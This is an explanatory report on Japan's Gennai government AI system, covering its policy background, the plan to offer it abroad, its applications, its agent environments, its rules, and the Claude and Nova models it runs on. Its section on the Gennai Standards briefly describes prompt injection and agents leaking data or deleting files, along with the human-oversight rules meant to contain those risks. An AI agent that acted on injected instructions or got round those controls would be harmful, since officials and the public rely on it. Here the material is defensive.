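# Gennai, Japan's government AI system, and the plan to sell it abroad

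## What is Gennai, and why did Japan's government build it?

Gennai is a generative AI system for Japanese civil servants. The Digital Agency, which is in charge of digital administration in Japan, built it in 2025 for its own staff of about 1,200. In May 2026 the agency began a trial across all ministries that is planned to reach about 180,000 officials. News reports that month said the agency's minister planned to offer the system to foreign governments, mainly in Southeast Asia. Gennai is the first product of Government AI, the government's wider programme for AI in its administration.

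Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. For text, it uses a large language model ("model" for short), a program that developers train on enormous amounts of writing to continue a text one fragment at a time with whatever is likely to come next. With enough training, a model can produce summaries, translations, letters and working computer code. But on its own it has no access to a ministry's files or to a law that parliament amended last month, and it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Some of Gennai's applications therefore search a set of official documents first and have the model answer from the passages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

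Gennai is an internal government website. An official signs in through the staff portal and picks an application, which passes the request to an AI model and returns the answer. Gennai had more than 40 applications by September 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a slide deck for a study group on AI in local government. Some are general tools for chat, translation or transcription, while others handle a single administrative task. The Digital Agency's February list of applications, *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026), includes a converter for "god Excel", office slang for spreadsheets laid out for printing, which software struggles to read.

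### What officials do with it

The best descriptions of daily use come from a survey that 110 of the agency's staff answered after the first three months. The Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) reproduces many of their comments, which often mention meeting minutes. An official takes rough notes, has Gennai turn them into minutes, and then corrects the result. One respondent said this saved about ten minutes each time. Another tried using a full transcript and got minutes with almost nothing in them, which the respondent blamed on an outdated model.

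Proofreading is another common use. Japanese official documents follow set conventions of wording and notation, and one application checks drafts against the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance. Several respondents liked getting a text checked without taking up a colleague's time.

Lawsy, an application for legal research, takes a question about legislation and writes a detailed report on it. One official drafting a ministerial ordinance used it for ideas on how to word and justify a provision. Others found it a good introduction to a law they knew nothing about. These impressions come from volunteers at an agency with many digital specialists, so they are better evidence of how officials use the tool than of how much it helps.

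Much of this work involves documents that officials may not paste into a public chatbot. Gennai accepts material up to Confidentiality Level 2, the middle sensitivity level in the government's information-handling rules, although each ministry decides what its own staff may enter.

### The name

The Japanese name, 源内, is a pun. It is the given name of Hiraga Gennai, an inventor and polymath of the Edo period (1603 to 1867), and it sounds much like "gen AI". The Digital Agency's official English overview, *Government AI GENAI*, gives only the derivation from "generative AI". The link to the inventor comes from a case study written with AI assistance by Apolitical, a network for public servants, but it is almost certainly correct because the characters are the same as his.

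The official English spelling is GENAI, pronounced "Gennai", but the Digital Agency has not always spelled it that way. Its English release of March 2026, *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees*, uses "GENNAI" in the title and "Gennai" in the text, while the logo it issued in July uses GENAI. In late November the agency published a manga in which Gennai appears as a person who solves the government's problems. Ken Akamatsu, a former manga author who is now a parliamentary vice-minister for digital affairs, drew it. ITmedia's *デジ庁のAI「源内」がまさかの擬人化* (2026) reported that some readers were charmed, while others thought the agency had more pressing business because it had disclosed a data leak in another government IT service ten days earlier.

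### The government's reasons

The Digital Agency's first argument is demographic. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, which leaves fewer future civil servants, and the agency concludes that public services cannot keep going without AI. The population trend is hard to dispute, but the agency has less support for its conclusion. When it declared generative AI indispensable to government in August 2025, its evidence was three months of usage counts and the staff survey, which did not include a measurement of how much work the system had saved overall. The demographic argument also explains why ministries should use AI but not why the state should have its own system, since it supports any AI that works, whoever makes it.

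The government also wants to encourage AI use outside the ministries. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), it admits that people in Japan do not yet use AI much in daily life or at work, and that investment lags behind even some countries with smaller economies. It proposes to start by using AI itself. The Japanese text invokes an old Chinese proverb, "begin with Kai", which in modern Japanese means that whoever proposes something should be the first to do it. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a set of slides from the start of the trial, says that officials who work with AI every day should come to understand it and so become better at promoting it in the industries they oversee. The agency also expects visible use by the state to reassure the public and attract private investment in AI. This theory of how firms respond to government is plausible,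 but Gennai's own usage figures cannot confirm it.

The remaining reason is industrial policy. Ministries are large customers, and the Digital Agency wants to use their demand to help Japanese AI companies grow. Under the plan in its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), officials try models from Japanese developers through Gennai, the agency passes the results back to the companies so that they can improve, and the government buys the good models from fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027. The agency also says that models from Japanese firms suit the vocabulary and values of Japanese administration, and that the country should not depend on others for such an important technology. Gennai still depended on foreign models in March 2026, when the models in its chat application came from two American companies, Amazon and Anthropic.

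These aims can conflict. Overworked officials want the strongest model available, while an agency trying to build up a domestic industry has reason to steer them towards a Japanese one. The Digital Agency's stated policy is to choose models by performance, whatever their country of origin, while also promoting domestic models.

### The policy decisions

Gennai came before most of the policy that now supports it. All of the agency's staff had access to it from 7 May 2025. In the same month the Diet, Japan's national parliament, passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (AI Act). The act affects Gennai indirectly, through the basic plan on AI that Article 18 provides for. The cabinet later set the terms for AI in the ministries in that plan. The law took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's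 news item *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), the government also set up an AI Strategic Headquarters under the Prime Minister.

On 13 June 2025 the cabinet adopted the Priority Plan for the Realisation of a Digital Society, the government's programme for digital policy. According to the summary in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAIの取組について* (2026), the plan committed the government to take the lead in using AI safely and to work towards "Government AI". This gave the agency a mandate to extend its experiment to other ministries, which it planned to do gradually. In August 2025 it planned to test the extension with some ministries from January 2026 and to offer Gennai from fiscal 2026 to the bodies that wanted it. In its economic package of 21 November the cabinet called for tests of Government AI in administrative work, and the supplementary budget for fiscal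 2025 set aside 4.4 billion yen for the agency's project.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi expanded the plan for Gennai on 19 December 2025, when she gave the AI Strategic Headquarters seven instructions. The first was to make full use of Gennai. More than 100,000 officials were to have access from May 2026, use it to work more creatively, and show the public what trustworthy AI is good for. "AI will dictate our national power," she told the meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. The schedule that the agency showed its advisers a month later included only a few hundred users outside the agency in the opening phase from January, so the agency had about four months to reach her target. In March 2026 it announced the trial for 180,000 officials.

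Four days after the instruction, on 23 December, the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan. It required the government to give staff at ministry headquarters prompt access to generative AI. Its longer-term goal was for all central government employees, including those in regional branches, to notice an improvement in the quality of their work. The list of measures in the Cabinet Office's English translation uses the name "Government AI" instead of Gennai. The plan also called for a mechanism to make managers start using AI first. The Digital Agency's own figures suggest why. In the first three months, half of its section chiefs had not used Gennai once, while junior staff and recruits from the private sector used it heavily. To put the plan into practice, the agency asked each ministry in the trial to work on staff attitudes, follow the government's guidelines on generative AI, and put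 a Chief AI Officer in charge.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) followed on 14 July, when the trial was already under way, and gives Gennai a larger role by name. The system is to embody "AI Sovereignty", which here means that the government can choose and run its AI without relying too heavily on any one company or model. The Digital Agency is to extend Gennai to regional branch offices, make active use of Japanese models, and help local governments by publishing program code under open-source licences, which let anyone use and change it. It is also to introduce AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering one request. In a separate passage that does not mention Gennai, the plan adds the Digital Agency to the ministries responsible for helping Japan's AI industry enter overseas markets, a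 task that the first plan had given to three other ministries.

A newer Priority Plan describes sovereignty in more practical terms. (The agency's slides date it 21 July 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.) Japan should be able to act on its own, switch to a substitute, and carry on if someone cuts off the supply, at every level from data and computing power to models and daily operation. For fiscal 2027 the government wants a system that chooses among several models according to the task and can switch if a supplier fails or withdraws. Within seven months, the official purpose of Gennai had widened from getting civil servants into the habit of using AI to include protecting the state from the loss of a supplier.

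### Why the agency did not buy a finished product

The agency built Gennai even though commercial AI assistants for offices were on sale well before 2025. Apolitical traces the decision to workshops that the agency had run for ministry staff since 2023. The workshops showed that AI needed considerable adjustment before anyone could test it on real administrative work, and that nobody could judge its usefulness without using confidential documents, which make up much of that work.

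Confidentiality alone does not explain why the government built Gennai itself, since a supplier could in principle run its own product inside a government-approved cloud. The Digital Agency gives two more direct reasons, neither of which is price. First, officials know their own procedures, so they can write an application for a narrow task and keep improving it in response to colleagues' complaints. By August 2025, three months after the launch, staff had 20 such applications to choose from, including help tools for the government's travel expenses and electronic approval systems, which few outside vendors would have had much reason to make. Second, the agency wants to be free to change suppliers. It keeps the parts of Gennai loosely connected so that it can replace one, such as a model, without rebuilding the rest.

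Building Gennai has also had drawbacks for users. In 2025, some survey respondents complained that its models were older than the ones they used privately, and one was frustrated that they couldn't help comparing them. The agency has since added newer models. It has also worked to catch up with products already on the market. In its September slides, it describes the two environments for AI agents that it introduced in October 2026 as equivalents of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

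The agency's in-house work consists of the applications, the changes to the website, and the rules on who may enter what information. It adapted the website from a template published by Amazon's cloud division, and it did not train the models. The system runs on the Government Cloud, a set of commercial cloud services that the agency has approved and configured for public bodies.

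## What did Japan announce about selling Gennai abroad, and why?

The plan to offer Gennai abroad became public in early May 2026, when the Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest-circulation daily, reported that Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto planned to offer it to governments in Southeast Asia. According to a short English summary of the report on a website that follows AI regulation, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan's Gennai AI Platform Goes Nationwide and Eyes Southeast Asian Export Market* (2026), Matsumoto wanted to present Gennai as an example of safe AI that a government manages itself. The summary doesn't include a list of countries, a price or a timetable. It also doesn't specify whether a foreign government would get a running service, a copy of the program code or only advice.

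Japan has not published terms for supplying Gennai abroad, so "offer" is a safer word than "sell" for what Matsumoto planned. The summary uses "offer" to describe the plan, while "export market" comes from its headline and the idea of Gennai as a product comes from its commentary. A government can offer software for money, as development aid or for free. The agency's practice at home doesn't show which Japan would choose, because the agency pays for the trial itself but expects ministries to pay out of their own budgets from fiscal 2027.

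The Tech Jacks Solutions summary is partly wrong about the rollout. It said the agency had reportedly completed the full rollout, to about 100,000 officials, by early May. By the Digital Agency's own count, about 100,000 had access on 29 May, but another 80,000 still had to wait until June or later, including staff at the defence, health and economy ministries. It is unclear whether the newspaper or the website made the mistake. A national daily is unlikely to invent a minister's plan, so the error casts little doubt on the plan itself, but it is a reason not to rely on the summary's exact wording. Matsumoto held a press conference on 12 May, the week after the report, but the English page for it, the Digital Agency's *Press Conference by Minister Matsumoto(May 12, 2026)* (2026), only refers readers to the Japanese version.

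### What the government put in writing

The agency's main papers on Gennai from May and September do not mention the plan. Its slides from the end of May, about three weeks after the newspaper report, give only domestic aims. The closest the agency comes to an international aim is its hope that AI will raise Japan's standing in the world. Its timetable runs to fiscal 2027 and beyond but has no phase for foreign users.

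The budget is also for domestic work. The agency divides the 4.4 billion yen for Government AI into nine projects, none of which funds talks with other governments, a foreign-language version of Gennai or a pilot abroad. Nearly all the projects already have a contractor. For example, the telecoms company KDDI supports users, NTT Data develops the platform, and the printing company Toppan collects and cleans data. One project funds videos about how the government uses AI.

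As of May, nobody seems to have prepared Gennai for Southeast Asia. Its general translation application covered Japanese and six other languages, but not Indonesian, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. Officials in Singapore or the Philippines could manage in English, and adding languages would probably be easy because the models can handle many more.

By late summer the Digital Agency was encouraging sales, but within Japan. At an online briefing on 25 August, it asked companies to build services on Gennai's open-source code and pitch them to government bodies, municipalities and businesses, according to its September slides. It had described a similar market in April, when it published the code. The agency's *Release of Government AI "GENAI" as Open Source Software (OSS)* (2026) concerns services for local governments and the growth of Japan's AI industry. Foreign governments can use the code too,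 without an agreement with Japan.

In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi gave separate instructions on Gennai and on taking Japanese AI abroad. The Gennai instruction dealt only with Japanese officials and the public. Her fourth instruction was about services that use trustworthy AI to solve social problems. She told ministers to draw on more than 400 billion yen of AI measures in the economic package, help regions and smaller companies grow, and roll the services out worldwide. She did not assign this task to a particular minister. Matsumoto could reasonably have counted Gennai among these services, since the agency presents it as an answer to a shrinking workforce, but the agency's papers do not make that connection.

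The second AI Basic Plan gave the agency a role in exports in July 2026, which is the strongest official basis for a plan like Matsumoto's. However, it came two months after the newspaper report, and the passage on exports does not mention Gennai. The passage also concerns companies, whereas Gennai belongs to the state. This difference may matter little in practice, because the agency would probably need a company to install the system abroad, maintain it and answer users' questions, much as its contractors do in Japan. A deal with a foreign government could therefore also bring work to a Japanese firm.

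In a video message for the publication of the *Digital Government Outlook*, Matsumoto presented Gennai as a contribution to international rule-making. He said that promoting trustworthy AI in government would be crucial to international frameworks for governing AI, according to the Digital Agency's summary. Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had already adopted similar language in January, in a joint statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026). The shared language might help a Japanese minister start a conversation about Gennai, but it does not commit anyone to try the system.

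### What happened to the plan

Matsumoto did not stay in office to carry out the plan. By October 2026 a new minister, Furukawa, was holding the agency's press conferences. Two searches of news coverage up to early December found no reports of talks, memoranda of understanding or customers abroad, only domestic stories about Gennai such as Nippon.com's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). The searches would miss quiet contacts between officials and could miss reports in Southeast Asian languages. A signed agreement would probably have attracted more attention, but the searches do not rule one out.

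It is also unclear whether the plan survived the change of minister. There is no published decision to adopt it, so Furukawa could let it lapse without cancelling anything. The agency's scheduled work for the rest of the fiscal year is all for Japan: choosing Japanese models to buy, developing an application that drafts answers for parliament, and preparing a second open-source release for about February 2027.

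### Why Japan might want to export it

The agency gives reasons in its papers for building Gennai but none for exporting it. Readers can only infer a motive from those reasons and from the government's wider policy.

One motive is trade. Over ten years, Japan's annual payments abroad for digital services such as cloud computing, software and online advertising rose by 7.6 trillion yen, while its annual receipts rose by only 2.9 trillion, so its annual balance worsened by 4.7 trillion yen. This gives the government a reason to look for digital services it can sell abroad.

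Gennai could do very little about this. If each of ASEAN's 11 members paid Japan 4.4 billion yen a year, equal to the whole project's allocation in the supplementary budget, the total would be about 48 billion yen, or 1% of the deterioration. Japan would not keep all of that if the exported system worked like the one at home, which runs on commercial cloud services and started the trial with American models in its chat application. Part of each payment would then go to American companies.

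Selling Gennai abroad with Japanese models would keep more of the money in Japan and give the models' developers a larger market than the ministries alone can provide, which would fit the agency's industrial policy. But one of the agency's arguments for these models is that they suit Japanese administration, which gives other countries little reason to buy them.

The government's target of 20 trillion yen in overseas sales by 2033 is for the content industry (anime, games, films and similar products), so income from Gennai would not count towards it.

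Another possible motive is fear of dependence. On 5 June 2026, a month after the newspaper report, Matsumoto told reporters that Japan had to press ahead with AI development "or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'". AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026) presents this as a warning about a new form of colonialism. According to The Star's *At risk of becoming an ‘AI colony’* (2026), Matsumoto was defending a bill that would let AI developers train models on data such as medical and criminal records without people's consent, which some opposition parties considered a risk to data security. He was arguing for looser rules at home, so the remark is poor evidence of why he wanted to take Gennai abroad.

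The newer Priority Plan calls for sovereignty in Government AI because of the same fear of dependence. Sovereignty is an official reason for building Gennai, but it supports exports only indirectly, if sales abroad help pay for Japanese alternatives. A Southeast Asian government persuaded by this argument would also have reason to hesitate before buying a Japanese system.

Japan was seeking AI partners more widely in the months after the May report. In July, a Kyodo story published in the South China Morning Post as *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) described AI dialogues with India, France and Malaysia. According to Kyodo, Tokyo was pitching its own technology to Asian partners and others because it feared foreign curbs on software. Of the three countries, only Malaysia is in Southeast Asia, and governments can discuss AI without either buying an office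 system. The story is good evidence of a diplomatic effort that Gennai could serve, but not that Gennai was part of it.

Selling Gennai abroad would not necessarily spread Japan's approach to regulation, as some commentators expect, because a foreign government could run the software under strict or loose laws. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells that places Gennai within Japan's preference for "soft law", which relies more on guidelines than on detailed binding rules. It concludes that Japan is offering its governance model as a competitor to the European Union's stricter AI Act. A government that used Gennai might adopt some of Japan's working practices, such as keeping officials involved in work they hand to AI and keeping data in the country, but it could also adopt these practices without Gennai.

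## How does Gennai work?

Gennai has four layers, according to a diagram in the Digital Agency's July 2026 notice, *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The top layer is the website that officials see, followed by the applications, the AI models, and the cloud services that supply the computing power.

The website keeps track of teams of users and the applications available to them. It passes each request to the application the official has chosen, which can run as a separate program. Another program lets the agency run Gennai for many ministries at once.

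An application gives a model instructions and tools for a particular job. In a simple example, the goal-setting checker, an official enters a draft work goal and a model checks whether it is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a deadline. The official could get much the same result by typing the five criteria into the general chat, but the application saves the typing and applies the same test for everyone. Other applications search a database or process files before they use a model.

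The models receive text from the apps and return text, and any official documents they need must be included in the request. Some of these documents belong to individual ministries, such as commentaries on laws and manuals for examining applications. The Digital Agency is also building a shared collection for the whole government, with laws, white papers and the official gazette back to May 1947, which it estimates at more than 18 million pages. The aim is to make answers depend less on what a model learned in training.

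The bottom layer is the Government Cloud, which includes services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. For fiscal 2026 the government added SAKURA internet, the only Japanese provider. Gennai's trial of Japanese models is the government's first use of SAKURA's service within the Government Cloud.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an official at the Digital Agency wants to know whether the law allows a ministry to accept a certain notification by email. The official opens the staff portal and clicks through to Gennai. The agency's slides show this link, but not how the system checks the official's identity or whether a single sign-on covers both sites. An application that searches restricted documents needs to identify the user, and the agency plans to include a mechanism in its next open-source release to ensure that applications receive a reliable user identifier.

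The official then chooses Lawsy, the legal research application, and types in the question. The general chat would also answer, but it might rely only on the model's training data, which could predate the latest amendment. Lawsy consults legislation and shows the basis for its answer. The agency's slides do not describe every step inside Lawsy, but systems that use retrieval-augmented generation usually work the same way.

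Developers first split the documents into short passages and build a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software looks for the passages that best match it by shared words, similar meaning or both. It adds them to the question, along with an instruction to answer from them, and sends everything to the model. The model does not change, so if the Diet amends a law, the agency has to update the documents but not retrain the model.

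After Lawsy returns a detailed report, the official should open the provisions it cites, check whether they support the answer, and correct the text before using it. The official can catch a misread provision by comparing the report with the original. A missed exception in another law is harder to catch, because the report may still look well argued and every citation may be accurate. The official needs to know the field well enough to notice the gap.

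In November 2025 the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer explained that applications, not the cloud, have to control who may see which data and check what the models return.

### The main applications

Officials use the most general application, chat, to think through problems and to draft, reword, summarise or translate text. They can choose among several models. Most of the other applications in the Digital Agency's list of 29 May 2026 have a narrower purpose.

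For legal and policy research, officials can use other tools alongside Lawsy. One shows how laws, official reports and parliamentary answers have used a particular expression. Another traces the history of a policy and produces a report with sources and a confidence rating. The sources are probably more useful than the rating, because a model can give a wrong answer a high rating.

One version of the proofreading application accepts Office files and PDFs. Proofreading is one of the safer uses of a model because the official already knows what the text should mean and can reject a bad correction.

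The subsidy application searches jGrants, the government's subsidy database. An official enters a keyword or a field, and the application finds related schemes and lists their conditions, amounts and deadlines. That could help someone designing a new subsidy avoid duplicating an old one.

Several help tools answer questions about the government's internal systems. One searches the manuals and frequently asked questions for EASY, the electronic approval system. Others cover SEABIS, which handles travel expenses, fees and equipment management. Retrieval-augmented generation suits this work because the manuals are limited in scope, and a user who follows a wrong instruction often finds out quickly.

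The spreadsheet converter turns "god Excel" files into plain tables. Officials can then open the result in a data-analysis application, which compiles statistics, reports and dashboards. Another tool uses a model to process the text in a spreadsheet row by row, up to 100,000 rows.

Bulk processing also helps with public consultations, which can bring in thousands or tens of thousands of comments. An application splits the comments, labels them by topic and exports them to a spreadsheet. It was still under consideration in May, but by September the agency presented it as part of Gennai. The September slides also describe a tool for freedom-of-information requests. It looks up rulings by courts and a review board in similar cases and analyses whether the law allows the ministry to withhold a passage. Mistakes here would matter more than in a travel-expenses query, because they could expose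 someone's personal details or withhold information the public has a right to see.

### What "closed" means

Gennai runs in commercial data centres and uses other companies' models, and its agents can search the web. Journalists sometimes describe it as closed, as in Digital Today's *Japan disaster minister reveals use of closed network AI Gennai*. This is misleading because it suggests that Gennai runs on government premises with no connection to outside companies.

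Gennai restricts how officials' data is handled. The agency's design principles require models to process requests within the Government Cloud in Japan, and the data has to stay in the country. The agency's contracts bar the use of officials' inputs and the models' answers for training. AI services on the Government Cloud do not permanently store what they receive, according to the chief cloud officer's slides. An official can therefore use an American company's model without sending text to that company's public chatbot.

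The Government Cloud adds more general protections. Providers must pass a government security assessment called ISMAP. The agency contracts with them directly under Japanese law and gives each system its own separate environment. It encrypts stored data and controls the keys. People who manage systems on the cloud must prove their identity, and the agency's slides show them doing this with Japan's national ID card and a second authentication device.

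These measures still require some trust in the providers. Encryption protects stored documents, but a model ordinarily needs readable text, so the safety of a request during processing depends on how well the provider isolates the data and whether it follows the contract. An American provider also remains subject to American law, whatever law governs its contract with Japan. The agency says it is looking into techniques that would protect data without requiring trust in anyone.

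Officials may enter information into Gennai up to Confidentiality Level 2, the middle of three levels in the government's common security standards. Level 2 covers information that a ministry could probably refuse to release under the freedom-of-information law, such as personal details, companies' trade secrets or unfinished internal discussions. Level 3 information, which needs the protection of a secret document, is not allowed. Level 1 is everything else. An official may enter an unpublished draft or an internal memo if the ministry's own rules allow it.

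Level 2 material is often quite ordinary. For example, the government's guidance for ministries on using ChatGPT, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024), is marked Level 2 and restricted to government staff. It covers an earlier arrangement in which ministries had to report their use of generative AI to a central AI strategy team. Ministries now set their own rules for Gennai, so officials in different ministries may have different permissions for the same kind of document.

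### Agents and skills

An agent receives a goal and works out some of the procedure itself, whereas an ordinary application follows a procedure its developers planned. The software sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as web search or file editing. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The agency wants agents because its fixed applications work poorly for tasks that involve many files, large amounts of data, or criteria specific to public administration.

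On 20 October 2026 the agency began introducing agent chat, the first of two agent environments, to the ministries in stages. An official describes a task in everyday language, and the agent can read files, search the web, carry out several steps in a row, and deliver the result as a document or other file. The main public account of the launch is *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site.

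The agency aims to introduce the second environment, a personal workshop called Gennai Kōbō (源内工房), by about December. It will give an official a separate server with an AI agent for writing software. The agent will be able to open any website, run commands, and link dozens or even hundreds of steps. An official could use it to compare information from many sites or build a working prototype of an application.

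The agency says that, according to its own research, no other government has offered agents this advanced to ordinary staff on a scale of 180,000 people. That scale is still mostly a plan, because the ministries are getting agent chat gradually and officials will have to qualify before they can use the workshop.

Officials can also teach agents how their office works by writing "skills". A skill sets out the steps of a task, the criteria for decisions, the documents to consult, the format of the result and how to handle exceptions. Someone who handles subsidy applications could write down the order of the checks and what to do when a form is missing. An agent or the official's successor could then follow the procedure. Much of this is now known only to experienced staff, which is a particular problem for a shrinking civil service.

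The agency wants ministries to share skills through the Gennai Library, which it called a marketplace in September. Officials will be able to download and adapt other ministries' skills. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an online news summary, reports that the agency plans to open the library by the end of the fiscal year. Sharing could save a lot of duplicated effort, but an outdated rule in a skill would do more damage if 20 offices had copied it, so someone has to keep popular skills up to date.

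Few officials have much experience of building agents so far. The agency organised its first session for officials to make their own prototypes, scheduled for 17 November. It involved 34 people from 27 organisations, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026). About 20 technical advisers from 11 companies were to help them, so the session could show what officials can build with expert help, but not how they would manage alone.

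### The Gennai Standards

The agency published rules for Gennai on the day it launched agent chat. Their full title refers to governance, security and safety, but the agency calls them the Gennai Standards. It wrote them with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that works on methods for evaluating AI. The rules start with a general chapter, followed by one each for users, managers and the agency's developers.

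Broader rules already applied. In May 2025 the government adopted a binding guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, which the Digital Agency published in a revised version in June 2026. It covers chief AI officers, high-risk uses and risk management for all such systems. The Gennai Standards deal with one system in more detail. They contain 11 basic principles for users, which 春夏冬 describes as follows:

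- Officials should use AI actively in daily work, try it on new tasks, and not avoid it excessively.
- They must keep a human in control by checking, correcting, approving or stopping the AI's work at suitable points. They may not copy output into official documents without checking it.
- They must not treat AI output as fact. They should confirm important information in laws or other original sources and verify calculations by another method.
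- For work, they may use only AI services that their organisation has approved, even if another service is more convenient.
- They may use AI to search for information about a person only when their duties require it. They may not use it to infer beliefs that the person has not disclosed, predict the person's behaviour, or build a profile from several sources.
- They should control costs by keeping requests short, avoiding needless output, and choosing a model no more powerful than the task requires. Suppliers charge by the token, a small fragment of text, for both requests and answers.
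- They should improve their knowledge of AI and maintain ethical standards.
- They should preserve their own expertise and judgement.
- They should watch for prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions, often hidden in a document or web page, to make an AI system misbehave.
- They should match their precautions to the risk.
- They must consider whether a use is high-risk. If it probably is, they have to report its purpose, method, risks and safeguards to the ministry's chief AI officer.

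Agent chat has extra rules because an early mistake can affect every later step, and an agent can delete or overwrite files. Officials should back up important files, limit what the agent may work on, check what it is about to do, and inspect the result. They must accept warnings in a pop-up window before starting.

Access to the workshop is stricter. Officials must meet a certain standard, for example in a test of AI knowledge, and a manager must confirm that they have met it. They must define the purpose of the work, the information involved and any outside connections, and test software before running or publishing it. Anyone who notices something abnormal must stop at once and report it. The rules are strict partly because an agent with unrestricted web access could pick up compromised software and leak data.

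Managers in the ministries must monitor usage and costs and supervise both environments. The agency's developers must keep development, testing and live operation separate, get approval for changes to the live system, and give people and programs no more access than they need. They must also keep activity records that nobody can alter.

The rules for developers put technical limits on what can go wrong, but many of the rules for users depend on officials' diligence. Someone with a deadline may skim a long answer instead of checking it against the original sources, especially if earlier answers were correct. Agents worsen the problem, because closely reviewing hundreds of steps would take up much of the time the agent saved.

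The agency advertises the workshop as a tool that requires no specialist knowledge, but the Standards forbid officials to run any process they do not understand. An official who cannot read program code may struggle to comply. The test and the manager's confirmation should keep out complete beginners, but they can't guarantee that a user will understand each new program. The government is considering further rules on agents in its general guideline, including a proposal that an official should confirm irreversible actions, such as sending money.

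### The report of 500 tasks

On 10 May 2026, five months before the launch, the business newspaper Nikkei reported that agents in Gennai would handle more than 500 government tasks, such as drafting budget requests and processing applications. Despite its headline, an English summary of the report, *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year* (Seo, 2026), describes more than 500 uses as a long-term expectation. Only the introduction of the agents was due by the end of 2026.

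Nikkei reported the timing of the agent environment more accurately than the agency's slides from the end of May, which scheduled it for fiscal 2027. The newspaper was also right that officials would be able to build tools without programming and later share them between ministries.

In September the agency estimated that the whole government might produce between 10,000 and several tens of thousands of skills. That is at least twenty times the figure from May, but the two can't be compared directly because the May figure counted applications. One application could draw on many skills, and a skill might cover only a small part of a task. Both figures are forecasts, and neither shows how many tasks agents perform now.

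Nikkei also described more independent agents than the Standards allow, saying they would make their own judgements and automatically learn new information, such as changes to public tender criteria. The Standards require an official to understand the basis and limits of an agent's work, make the final decision and take responsibility for it. An agent may therefore prepare a budget request or examine an application, but may not decide the outcome. If agents do eventually help with 500 tasks, the time they save will depend partly on how long officials need to check their work.

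## Whose AI models does Gennai run on?

The models in Gennai's chat come from two American companies. Anthropic supplies Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Claude Haiku, a smaller and faster one. Amazon supplies Nova Lite, a low-cost model. A Japanese model translates between Japanese and English. The Digital Agency scheduled an autumn 2026 trial of three more Japanese models in the chat.

The line-up has changed since the agency's staff began using Gennai in May 2025. In the first three months one of the ten most popular applications was Gemini Playground, which combined a model with web search, according to slides that the agency published under its Japanese name, デジタル庁 (2026). Gemini is Google's family of models. Since then the Digital Agency has listed these models for the chat:

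| Date of the list | Models in the chat |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Lite |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Lite |
| 29 May 2026 | The same four |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Lite |

The September list is the latest, but the date on it is doubtful. The Digital Agency labelled it "as of March 2026", the same label it had used in May for a list of four models. The agency probably dropped Sonnet 4.5 between May and September and forgot to change the date.

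The agency does not name a model for most of Gennai's other applications, though the general translation tool offers Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others. In its September slides, the agency does not say which model runs the two agent environments. Nobody outside the government can therefore work out what share of Gennai's work uses American models, but officials who use the chat have had no Japanese model to choose outside the trial.

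### The agreement with OpenAI

Some reports describe Gennai as an OpenAI product, as in CoinCentral's headline *Japan Expands AI Integration in Government with OpenAI’s Gennai Platform* (2025). The mistake probably comes from OpenAI's announcement of 2 October 2025, which called Gennai "a new AI tool powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology" (OpenAI, 2025). By then the agency's staff had been using Gennai for almost five months.

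The agreement was narrower than that description. The agency would give its own employees a tool based on an OpenAI model, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025). It would also consider developing an application for administrative work with OpenAI, and hoped to offer the results to other ministries from fiscal 2026. OpenAI said it would explore certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment.

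It is unclear what came of this. No OpenAI model appears in the agency's lists of chat models since November 2025 or in its fuller lists of applications from February and May 2026. The agency may have given its staff a separate tool that these lists leave out. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026) presents the addition of an OpenAI service as news from late November 2026, but the terms it describes match the 2025 agreement so closely that it is almost certainly a late summary of the original notice.

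### Japanese models

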